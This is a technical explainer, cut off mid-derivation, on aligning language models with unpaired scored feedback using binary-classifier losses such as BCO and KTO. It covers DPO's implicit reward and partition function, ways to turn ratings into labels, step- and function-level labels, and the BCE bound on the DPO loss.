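# Binary classification losses for aligning language models with unpaired, scored examples

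## Unpaired scores, implicit rewards and the DPO loss

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on sample instructions with good answers, and a last stage adjusts it to people's judgements of its answers. Most methods for this last stage learn from comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Products in everyday use mostly collect single responses, each with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a rating from 1 to 5.

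Unpaired scored data suits a binary classifier, a program that learns to sort responses into two classes, here desirable and undesirable. Three methods from 2024, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), build the classifier out of the language model. They score a response using the probability that the model assigns to it, so training the classifier changes what the model writes, and the trained model can also rate responses. All three take this score from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method for paired comparisons.

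### Chat logs and the missing second response

In the spring of 2025, 372 developers at Google had about 36,000 turns of conversation with an internal coding assistant that had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that developers rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, and attributes this to their having little reason to interrupt their work. The figures come from one company's tool, but feedback data commonly has few labels, each on a single response.

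Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that most data from user logs takes this form, while pairs generally come from paid raters. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, likewise say that binary feedback is more abundant than preferences, and cheaper and faster to collect. But the amount of feedback depends on traffic. At the rate in Google's logs, a million turns would yield only about 6,000 ratings.

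A small invented log shows the problem:

| Prompt | Response | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a birthday poem | Twelve rhyming lines | Thumbs-up |
| Request to repair a failing build | A patch that does not compile | Thumbs-down |
| Question about a tax form | A correct but long explanation | 4 out of 5 |

DPO trains on a prompt, two responses to it and a record of which one someone preferred, but each row here has only one response. Pairing the poem with the patch does not help, since nobody compared them and they answer different requests. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) give a realistic example of this problem in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, where an assistant that writes well and codes badly will collect its thumbs-up mostly on writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly on coding prompts. A developer could sample a second response to every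 prompt and pay someone to compare the two, but using the logs was supposed to avoid that expense.

Even a dataset with several scored responses per prompt can't be used directly for DPO. According to *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), earlier work usually paired the best response with a random one of the others and discarded the remaining responses and all the scores. This is wasteful because scoring K responses takes only K judgements, while comparing every pair takes K(K−1)/2.

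### The objective and its optimal policy

DPO has its roots in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict people's choices, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, R(x,y) for the reward, and π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to y after x. (Reinforcement learning calls such a model a policy.) The second step then maximises

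E[R(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the model's own responses to them. Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The KL divergence is the average of log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses from the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

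The penalty keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference for the same reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

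This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, writing out the KL term turns the objective into the average of R(x,y) − β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns maximising into minimising, and moving the reward inside the logarithm leaves the average of

log( π_θ(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β)] )

The bracket in the denominator is positive for every response, but its values do not add up to 1. Their sum is the partition function:

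Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β)

Dividing the bracket by Z(x) makes it a proper probability distribution, π*, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π_θ ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π_θ, only the KL term matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π_θ equals π*. So the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled. At β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds over the other are multiplied by e, about 2.7. The result assumes that the model can represent any distribution, which a real network can only approximate.

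### The implicit reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

R(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Anyone with the two models can compute the first term on the right. The same expression makes sense for a model that is still in training, and there it is the implicit reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Suppose the trained model gives a response a log-probability of −42 (the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens) and the reference model gives it −45. The difference is 3, so the trained model is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce this response. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If another response to the same prompt has a log-probability of −50 under the trained model and −49 under the reference model, its implicit reward is −0.1. At the start of training the two models are identical,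 so every implicit reward is zero.

Ethayarajh and colleagues write the implicit reward at the optimum as r(x,y) = R(x,y) − β log Z(x), where R(x,y) is the true reward and β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The whole difficulty with unpaired data comes from the β log Z(x) term.

### How the partition function cancels for pairs

To learn from comparisons, DPO needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. It takes the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is

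exp(R(x,y₁)) / [exp(R(x,y₁)) + exp(R(x,y₂))] = σ(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Call the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l, and substitute the expression for R from above:

R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l) = β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] + β log Z(x) − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − β log Z(x)

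Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two β log Z(x) terms are equal and cancel. For responses to different prompts, x₁ and x₂, the unknown difference β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) would remain, which is the algebraic reason the poem and the patch do not make a pair.

Putting the trained model in place of the optimal one leaves the difference of two implicit rewards, r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l), which is the pair margin. DPO minimises the average negative log-probability of the choices that people made:

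L_DPO = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))]

For the two responses in the worked example, the pair margin is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. The predicted probability of the recorded choice is σ(0.4), about 0.60, and the loss is 0.51, down from log 2, or about 0.69, at the start of training. The calculation needs two log-probabilities from each model. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its two log-probabilities once, before training.

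The gradient shows what each training step does:

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(−pair margin) × (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))]

A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The weight σ(−pair margin) scales this step. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.40 in the worked example, and close to 1 when the margin is large and negative. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing this weight could make the model degenerate. (Their appendix prints the weight with its sign reversed; the formula in the main text is correct.) In their 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO.

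### DPO is already a classifier, of pairs

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) shows that the DPO loss is the logistic loss of a two-class classifier. The classifier's input is a pair of responses, its label is +1 if the first response won and −1 if the second did, and its prediction is the first response's reward minus the second's. Replacing the logistic loss with the hinge loss gives SLiC, and replacing it with the squared loss gives IPO. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so if a model can order every training pair correctly, training keeps pushing the reward gap between the winning and losing responses towards infinity.

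Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that this classifier compares the responses' probability ratios to the reference model, not their probabilities. A correct decision means that training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The rejected response may still be more likely, and both may have lost probability. If the preferred response's log-probability in the worked example instead falls from −45 to −47 and the rejected one's from −49 to −55, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −0.6. The pair margin is again 0.4, so the loss is the same as in the original example, although the model has become less likely to write either response.

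Wills and colleagues also show that the accuracy of these decisions falls below the best attainable by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to about 14 percentage points. They note that this accuracy does not fully measure the quality of what the model writes.

The Bradley-Terry model may also be wrong. It requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, they must prefer A to C exactly 90% of the time. If the real figure is 80%, no assignment of rewards can reproduce all three percentages, even though the preferences are not circular, and a larger network does not help. Single-response labels avoid this assumption because they involve no comparisons, but they also lose the cancellation.

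### One response at a time

With only one response per prompt, there is no second reward to subtract, so β log Z(x) stays in the equation. Richemond and colleagues point out that a method for single responses has to deal with this term, which pairwise methods can leave implicit.

Estimating Z(x) by sampling is impractical. Z(x) is the average of exp(R/β) over responses from the reference model, so the estimate would require sampling responses, scoring them and averaging exp(R/β). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that if rewards followed a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. The exponential gives high rewards so much weight that, at this β, the average depends almost entirely on responses whose rewards are around ten standard deviations above the mean, which are too rare to appear in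 any feasible sample.

To test whether a classifier could ignore the term and push the implicit reward above zero for every thumbs-up and below zero for every thumbs-down, suppose that β = 0.1 and that a decent response has a true reward of 0.2 at two prompts. At each prompt, the reference model gives this response a probability of 0.1 and has only one other response. The other response has a true reward of 0 at the hard prompt and 0.3 at the easy one.

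| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the alternative (reference probability 0.9) | 0 | 0.3 |
| β log Z(x) | 0.049 | 0.293 |
| Implicit reward of the decent response at the optimum | +0.151 | −0.093 |
| Its probability: reference model, then optimal policy | 0.10, then 0.45 | 0.10, then 0.04 |

A user might well give this response a thumbs-up at both prompts. The optimal policy makes it more likely at the hard prompt and less likely at the easy one, where the model usually does better. A classifier with its threshold fixed at zero would raise the response's probability at both prompts, which is wrong at the easy one. Paired data avoids this problem because subtracting the alternative's implicit reward gives the true difference at either prompt (0.2 at the hard one, −0.1 at the easy one).

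### The limit on implicit rewards at each prompt

A model's probabilities must sum to 1, and this ties together the implicit rewards of all the responses to a prompt. By definition exp(r(x,y)/β) is the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Averaging it over the reference model multiplies each ratio by π_ref(y|x), which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the trained model's probabilities:

E over π_ref of exp(r(x,y)/β) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = 1

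The equation holds for every prompt and throughout training, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. Rafailov and colleagues use it to identify which reward function DPO learns. Adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither the Bradley-Terry choices nor the optimal policy, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish between such rewards, but exactly one of them satisfies the equation. Chen and colleagues state the same constraint without β, so their version matches their working definition of the implicit reward only when β is 1.

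Implicit rewards therefore cannot rise for all responses to a prompt at once. If some go above zero, others must go below. The plain average of r(x,y) over the reference model's responses is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive. Each response's implicit reward also has its own ceiling, because no probability exceeds 1. At β = 0.1, the response with a reference log-probability of −45 can never have an implicit reward above 4.5.

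In a real training set, however, the constraint only weakly restricts the responses. A response with a log-probability of −45 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, and making it twenty times as likely barely reduces the probability of other responses. The probabilities of all the logged responses could rise or fall together, offset by changes in the probability of text that nobody rated. The constraint guarantees a balance at each prompt but doesn't determine where a particular response falls in it. A loss on single examples therefore has to supply a reference point for the implicit reward. BCO subtracts a running average of the implicit rewards in the data, and KTO subtracts an estimate of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model.

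## Turning scores into positive and negative labels

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is already a class label, but a rating from 1 to 5 is not. A developer who wants to train a classifier on ratings must first decide which of them count as positive. BCO and KTO use only the resulting label, so if a 3 counts as negative, both losses treat it exactly as they treat the lowest score. (NCA keeps the number and uses it as a weight.)

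### Where to put the threshold

The simplest rule labels a response positive if its score reaches a global threshold, which is the same for every prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest such a threshold for ratings, with larger weights for extreme scores. A global threshold works with one response per prompt, but it assumes that a given score means the same thing throughout the dataset.

A per-prompt threshold compares each score with the mean score for the same prompt. This requires at least two scored responses per prompt, because a single score always equals its own mean, and most chat logs don't have them. In the earlier example, a decent response has a true reward of 0.2 at both a hard prompt, where the reference model's average reward is 0.02, and an easy one, where the average is 0.29. The per-prompt threshold labels the response positive at the hard prompt and negative at the easy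 one, matching the direction in which the optimal policy moves its probability. A global threshold would give the response the same label at both prompts because the rewards are equal.

Even so, the mean is slightly too low a cut-off. The optimal policy raises a response's probability exactly when R(x,y) exceeds β log Z(x), which by Jensen's inequality is never below the reference model's mean reward. For the hard prompt, β log Z(x) is 0.049 and the mean is 0.02. The two are close when β is large, but as β shrinks, β log Z(x) approaches the reward of the best available response, and responses that are above the mean but below β log Z(x) should lose probability.

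A developer can also set two cut-offs and discard examples that score between them, on the assumption that middling scores are the least reliable. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a strict filter of this kind, which combines several evaluators' scores using cut-offs of 7 and 4 and a limit on variance. It kept 3.45% of the candidate responses, with average scores of 9.23 for the positives and 2.42 for the negatives. KTO then reached a very low training loss. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels were easy to separate, but warns that a low training loss alone is not evidence of generalisation.

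A filter this strict suits responses that a model can easily generate and score. It would leave about 200 of the roughly 6,000 ratings expected from a million turns like Google's. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data also has no middle scores to discard.

### What each conversion discards

HelpSteer2 is a public dataset with two responses to each prompt and helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. Most of its prompts come from real users' conversations with ChatGPT. In the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues labeled responses with a score of 4 as positive and those with 3 or below as negative. The table compares this threshold with the alternatives, using invented scores. The alternative with a middle band labels 4 as positive and 2 or below as negative, and discards 3.

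| Scores for one prompt | DPO | Global threshold at 4 | Per-prompt mean | Middle band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | One comparison | Two negatives | One positive, one negative | One negative |
| 4 and 4 | Nothing | Two positives | Nothing | Two positives |
| 4 and 1 | One comparison | One positive, one negative | One positive, one negative | One positive, one negative |
| 4 alone | Nothing | One positive | Nothing | One positive |

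When two responses to a prompt score 3 and 2, DPO raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, but the classifier gets two negatives and no information about which was better. When both score 4, DPO has nothing to train on, while the classifier gets two good examples. A global threshold preserves a comparison only when the two scores fall on opposite sides of it. Lowering the threshold to 3 would separate the 3 from the 2, but then a 4 and a 3 would both be positives.

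DPO and the per-prompt mean discard the absolute level of the scores. Both treat scores of 4 and 3 the same as scores of 1 and 0, so a poor answer becomes a positive example whenever the alternative is worse. These conversions also lose the size of the gap between scores, so DPO gets the same comparison from 4 and 1 as from 3 and 2.

The row with two 4s never occurred in the experiment. Jung and colleagues dropped tied pairs, which DPO cannot use, and for a fair comparison trained the classifier only on the remaining prompts. This left 7,221 prompts and 14,442 labelled responses, 38.65% of them positive. Two unequal scores cannot both be 4, so no prompt had more than one positive. About 5,580 prompts (77%) therefore had one positive and one negative, and the other 1,640 or so had two negatives. Unlike a log in which each prompt appears once, this training data consisted mostly of responses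 that would have made good pairs, and it excluded the tied prompts that only the classifier could have used.

Their 2024 version more closely resembled such a log. It used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from many models. It kept the responses of only one model at a time, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, and labeled a response positive only if its helpfulness score was 5, the maximum.

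Ethayarajh and colleagues had to convert comparisons into labels, because the standard academic datasets contained comparisons. They split each pair, labeling the preferred response positive and the rejected one negative. They call this assumption naive and expect that a more careful conversion would do better. Like a per-prompt threshold, it labels the better of two bad answers positive. It can also give the same response contradictory labels. If a dataset records that A beat B and B beat C, B is labeled negative in the first pair and positive in the second.

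To check that KTO did not depend on hidden pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained on a single response per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data from OpenAssistant, a dataset of volunteer-written conversations. Each remaining response still had the label that came from comparing it with another. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) notes that Diffusion-KTO, the version of KTO for image generators, also trains on desirable and undesirable sets derived from preferences. The paper adopts the same conversion to keep its own comparison fair.

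### Prompt difficulty and lenient raters

A score depends on at least three things: how good the response is for its prompt, how easy the prompt is, and how generous the rater is. A global threshold doesn't separate these, so it can label an ordinary answer to an easy question positive and an unusually good answer to a hard question negative.

In the UltraFeedback conversion, the labels varied with the type of prompt. When Jung and colleagues labeled only responses scoring 5 as positive, gpt-3.5-turbo's responses to chat-style prompts split fairly evenly between the classes. Its responses to question-answering prompts and to FLAN, a collection of conventional language-processing tasks, were positive much less often. The positives therefore came mainly from chat and the negatives mainly from the other tasks. The scores may be correct, because the model may really have been worse at those tasks.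 But if the labels mostly reflect that difference, the model can learn little from them about what a better answer would look like.

Discarding a middle band of scores can make the imbalance worse. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with an average score of 0.5, and half are hard, with an average of −0.5. Scores for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a single threshold at 0, 69% of the positives come from easy prompts. If positives must score above 1 and negatives below −1, this rises to 82%. The remaining labels reflect the quality of the responses more reliably, but they also depend more on the prompts.

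Raters can have a similar effect. If two raters each score 100 responses of equal quality, the lenient one might give 60 of them the top score and the strict one only 20. If both see a random mix of prompts, the difference only adds noise. But if the lenient rater handles poems and the strict one handles code, a classifier given only the topic predicts 70% of the labels correctly, compared with 60% for always guessing negative. A language model can fit these labels by making all the logged poems more likely and all the logged code less likely, including the good code.

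A developer who knows who gave each rating can subtract each rater's average from their scores, or label the top share of each rater's scores as positive. Both methods require a fair number of ratings per person and a similar mix of responses for every rater. Otherwise, the correction removes real differences in quality along with differences in leniency. Developers can't recover the original scores from thumbs-up data, because each user applied a private threshold before pressing the button. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue mathematically that KTO copes well with noisy and contradictory feedback, but they don't measure how much raters differ.

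### Labels from checking the answer

Some tasks need no rater because a program can check the answer. Automatic checks remove differences in leniency between raters, but the labels still depend on how difficult the problem is, since nearly every attempt at a hard problem fails.

In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models in repeated rounds on mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, the current model wrote eight solutions to a problem, and a script compared each final answer with the known one. The researchers skipped the problem for that round if all eight were right, and added the reference solution as a positive example if all eight were wrong. Every remaining problem could therefore supply both positive and negative examples, as it would under a per-prompt threshold.

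A label on the final answer still covers the whole solution. If a model makes an arithmetic slip in the last of five steps, the label counts against all five. Lin and colleagues therefore had another language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, mark each step as correct or incorrect. The log-ratio behind a step's implicit reward is

log[π_θ(step | prompt and earlier steps) / π_ref(step | prompt and earlier steps)]

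A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so these step terms add up to the log-ratio for the whole solution. Step-KTO applies the KTO loss to the whole solution using the answer label and to each step using the step label, then adds the two losses. In the example, the step loss raises the probability of the first four steps and lowers that of the fifth.

Three rounds of training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 53.4% to 60.6% with ordinary KTO and to 63.2% with Step-KTO. Each of these scores has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the gap between the two methods is at most weak evidence that Step-KTO is better. On 40 problems from the 2023 AMC competition, the model solved 14 both before training and after KTO, and 19 after Step-KTO. On 30 harder problems from the 2024 AIME, it solved 5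 after training with either method. After one round of training Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.6% with KTO and 76.2% with Step-KTO, a difference of three problems.

Lin and colleagues also measured the share of correct answers that rested on a faulty step, again using a language model to find the errors. It fell from 27.3% to 21.1% with KTO and to 19.9% with Step-KTO, so labels on the final answer alone produced most of the improvement. They acknowledge that answer checks also make mistakes, since a valid answer in an unexpected format can fail the comparison and become a negative example.

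### Labels on the functions of a program

Whole-program tests also set a coarse threshold, since a program that fails on one unusual input gets the same label as one that does not run. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts Step-KTO to code by treating each function as a step and running tests on it.

The researchers first had a code model rewrite each reference solution as several functions, and kept the rewrite if it still passed the original tests. The code model then wrote tests for each function, which the reference version had to pass. Next, the model being trained filled in the empty functions eight times. To label a function, the researchers inserted it into the reference program, where all the other functions were correct, and ran its tests. They labeled the whole program separately, using the original tests.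 For each problem, they kept at most one passing and one failing program. When a problem had only one of the two, KTO could use it but DPO could not.

The researchers obtained at least one valid test for about 83% of the functions they could test. To check the tests' quality, they introduced small errors into the reference functions, and the tests caught 92.6% of these errors. When they replaced the functions labelled faulty in failing programs with the reference versions, 74.9% of the programs passed. Replacing the same number of functions labelled correct repaired only 1.2%, which is good evidence that the labels locate the fault.

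The two kinds of label sometimes disagree. One program for scheduling tasks passed all its original tests although one of its functions left out a term needed for some inputs. A developer might be tempted to ignore such conflicts as noise. Nechnech and colleagues tried this on a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, and most of the benefit disappeared:

| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
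|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| KTO with whole-program labels | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| Function labels added, conflicts ignored | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Function labels added, conflicts kept | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The paper reports gains over KTO of 11.3% and 9.5%, but these are relative increases from low starting rates. The gain on BigCodeBench Hard amounts to two of its 148 tasks. It recurred in all three training runs with different random seeds, so it is less likely to be an accident of training, but the benchmark is still small. The two methods were nearly equal on easier benchmarks. The method also suits only problems whose solutions can be divided into functions that a test can run separately. Among problems from TACO, one of the two training sources, only 43.9% of the rewritten solutions still passed their tests.

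Running the tests mattered. When Nechnech and colleagues instead used GPT-5.4 mini to judge the functions by reading the code and the tests, its labels matched the test results 73.2% of the time. It correctly labelled 94.1% of the faulty functions but only 52.2% of the correct ones, so nearly half of the functions that should have been positive became negative. Training on these labels cut the BigCodeBench Hard score by about a quarter, to below that of KTO with no function labels. Step-KTO also took its step labels from a language model, but that judge worked on mathematics and had a reference solution for comparison.

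## Binary cross-entropy on the implicit reward

Once every response has a positive or negative label, a developer can train on the labels with binary cross-entropy (BCE), the loss of ordinary logistic regression. The logit, the number that the logistic function turns into a probability of the positive class, is here the margin, r(x,y) − δ, where δ is the reference point. The language model therefore predicts a thumbs-up with probability σ(r − δ), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true label:

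- for a positive example, −log σ(r − δ)
- for a negative example, −log σ(δ − r)

With δ = 0, at the start of training every prediction is 0.5 and every loss is log 2, as in DPO. Once a response has an implicit reward of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the prediction is 0.57, and the loss is 0.55 if the label is positive and 0.85 if it is negative.

With δ held constant, the gradients are −β σ(δ − r) ∇log π_θ(y|x) for a positive example and β σ(r − δ) ∇log π_θ(y|x) for a negative one. Gradient descent therefore raises the log-probability of positives and lowers that of negatives. The sigmoid factor weights each example by the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, so a response already classified correctly with high confidence has little effect on the update, while a badly misclassified one gets a weight close to 1.

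*ULMA* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early form of this loss, called point-wise DPO, a few months before BCO appeared. Its derivation keeps the partition function and uses r(x,y) + β log Z(x) as the logit, which equals the true reward at the optimum. The reference point is then −β log Z(x), which varies by prompt. Z(x) is impractical to estimate, so the experiments approximate it as 1, which sets δ to zero for every prompt and leaves unshifted BCE.

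### The bound on the DPO loss

Jung and colleagues justify the classifier by its relation to DPO. Take a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, with implicit rewards r_w and r_l, and write a = r_w − δ and b = δ − r_l. The BCE for the two responses is

log(1 + e^−a) + log(1 + e^−b) = log[(1 + e^−a)(1 + e^−b)] = log(1 + e^−a + e^−b + e^−(a+b))

The reference point δ cancels in the sum a + b, leaving the pair margin, r_w − r_l. The DPO loss for the pair is therefore log(1 + e^−(a+b)). The BCE adds e^−a + e^−b inside the logarithm, which is always positive, so the BCE exceeds the DPO loss for any δ.

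Jung and colleagues call e^−a + e^−b the error term. Moving δ changes the error term but not the pair margin, so the δ that minimizes the error term also minimizes the gap between the losses. The product of e^−a and e^−b is fixed at e^−(a+b), and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The error term is therefore smallest when a = b, which makes δ the midpoint of the two rewards, (r_w + r_l)/2.

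When the reward shift is the midpoint of r_w and r_l, the BCE depends only on the pair's margin, m = r_w − r_l. It equals 2 log(1 + e^(−m/2)), which is twice the logistic loss at half the margin. Its gap from the DPO loss is largest at m = 0, where it is log 2, and shrinks as the margin grows in either direction. Without the shift, the gap is unbounded. For example, if r_w = −10 and r_l = −12, the DPO loss is 0.127 and the unshifted BCE is about 10.

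As Jung and colleagues say, the bound tightens in absolute terms as training proceeds, but the ratio of the losses grows. Midpoint BCE is twice the DPO loss at m = 0, about 5 times as large at m = 2 and 39 times as large at m = 6. At m = 6, DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.002 and midpoint BCE gives it 0.047, so the classifier keeps separating pairs that DPO has practically stopped separating.

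### A reference point without pairs

Unpaired data has no midpoints, because no prompt need have both a preferred and a rejected response. BCO replaces them with one number for the whole dataset:

δ = ½ (average r over positives + average r over negatives)

BCO's δ gives the positive and negative classes equal weight, however many examples each has. If the data consists of pairs, δ equals the average of the midpoints between the two implicit rewards in each pair. Suppose positives make up 38.65% of the data, as in the HelpSteer2 conversion, and have an average implicit reward of 0.4, while the negatives average −0.2. Then δ is 0.1, whereas the plain average over all examples would be about 0.03.

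The implicit rewards change with every training step, and a single batch gives a noisy estimate of their averages. BCO therefore uses an exponential moving average, which moves δ a small fraction α of the way towards each new batch's value. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this update, but with a sum over the batch where its definition uses averages. With α = 0.1 and a current δ of −0.5, a batch whose positives average −0.2 and whose negatives average −1.0 has a value of −0.6 and moves δ to −0.51.

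### When both responses lose probability

The shift changes how the classifier treats good responses that have become less likely. Suppose the preferred response in a pair has an implicit reward of −1 and the rejected one −3. At β = 0.1, the preferred response is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model, and the rejected one is about 10 trillion times less likely.

| Loss | Value | Upward weight on the preferred response | Downward weight on the rejected response |
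|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BCE with δ = 0 | 1.362 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| BCE with δ = −2, the midpoint | 0.627 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Under unshifted BCE, the preferred response is a misclassified positive, and most of the gradient goes toward raising its reward. DPO and midpoint BCE push the two rewards apart with equal weights and don't reverse their common fall. Of the three losses, only unshifted BCE penalizes that fall. If the rewards were 1 and −1, with the same pair margin, its loss would drop from 1.362 to 0.627, while DPO's would stay at 0.127 and midpoint BCE's at 0.627.

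When δ is a moving average, it lags behind falling rewards and slows their decline until it catches up. For example, if δ has only reached −1 when the preferred response has a reward of −1 and the rejected one has a reward of −3, the upward weight on the preferred response is 0.5 and the downward weight on the rejected one is 0.12.

Jung and colleagues observed this difference in training when they plotted an estimate of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which measures how far the trained model diverges from the reference model, averaged over the reference model's responses. BCO reached about the same level as DPO, while unshifted BCE levelled off much lower. They computed the estimate as minus the average log-ratio over the preferred and rejected training responses. A high value therefore means that these responses lost a lot of probability on average, whether or not the estimate of the KL divergence is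 accurate.

They regard this fall as necessary because the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses must drop if the model changes at all. But that average barely constrains the few responses in a dataset, so the preferred ones need not lose probability. Still, the shifted loss did better than the unshifted one in their win-rate comparisons, so keeping the probability of the preferred responses from falling was not enough to produce a better model.

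The output lengths also suggest that the shift makes BCO behave like DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B wrote responses averaging 333 tokens with BCO, 326 with DPO and 283 with unshifted BCE.

### Where the bound stops helping

The bound is correct, but it supports less than the phrase "implicitly minimizes the DPO loss" suggests. One reason is that the midpoint result applies to a single pair, but BCO uses the same δ for every prompt. For example, the data might contain the earlier pair and a second pair, from another prompt, with rewards of 3 and 1. Both pairs have the right order and a margin of 2, so DPO's loss is 0.127 on each. Their midpoints are −2 and 2, and BCO's δ is the average, 0. The BCE is then 1.362 on each pair, compared with 0.627 if each pair used its own midpoint.

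The classifier now gets one response wrong at each prompt, because the preferred response at the first has an implicit reward below δ and the rejected response at the second has one above it. Most of the gradient raises the first reward and lowers the second, which brings the two prompts' rewards to a common level. That level has no meaning in itself, because the normalisation constraint applies to each prompt separately.

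The bound is also not very informative about truly unpaired data. Its proof needs a positive and a negative example but never uses the fact that they answer the same prompt. For a log of single responses, it therefore holds for every combination of a positive with a negative, such as a birthday poem with a code patch that does not compile. BCE then bounds the average of −log σ(r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂)) over all such combinations. This average has the same form as the DPO loss, but nobody made these comparisons, and the partition functions do not cancel because the prompts differ. Minimising it pushes the implicit reward of every thumbs-up response above that of every thumbs-down response in the dataset.

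Even with perfect pairs and a separate δ for each, the model that minimizes the upper bound need not minimize the DPO loss. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and leave its practical effect open. Seeing the difference requires finding the minimum of BCE.

### The density ratio at the minimum

Let p₊(y|x) be the share of the positive examples at prompt x in which the response is y, and p₋(y|x) the same share for the negatives. Suppose that the classes are balanced and have the same distribution of prompts. Suppose also that the model can give each response any margin it likes, ignoring for the moment that probabilities must sum to 1. For one response with margin s, the contribution to the expected loss is proportional to

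−p₊(y|x) log σ(s) − p₋(y|x) log σ(−s)

The derivative with respect to s is −p₊(y|x) σ(−s) + p₋(y|x) σ(s). Setting it to zero gives σ(s)/σ(−s) = p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x), and since σ(s)/σ(−s) = e^s,

r(x,y) − δ = log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]

The best margin is thus the logarithm of a density ratio, which is the frequency of a response among the positives divided by its frequency among the negatives. A response four times as common among the positives as among the negatives gets a margin of log 4, or 1.39, and a predicted thumbs-up probability of 0.8. If the two classes have different prompts, the density ratio also includes the ratio of the prompt frequencies, which density-ratio weights are meant to remove.

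Converting the margin back into a policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) [p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]^(1/β)

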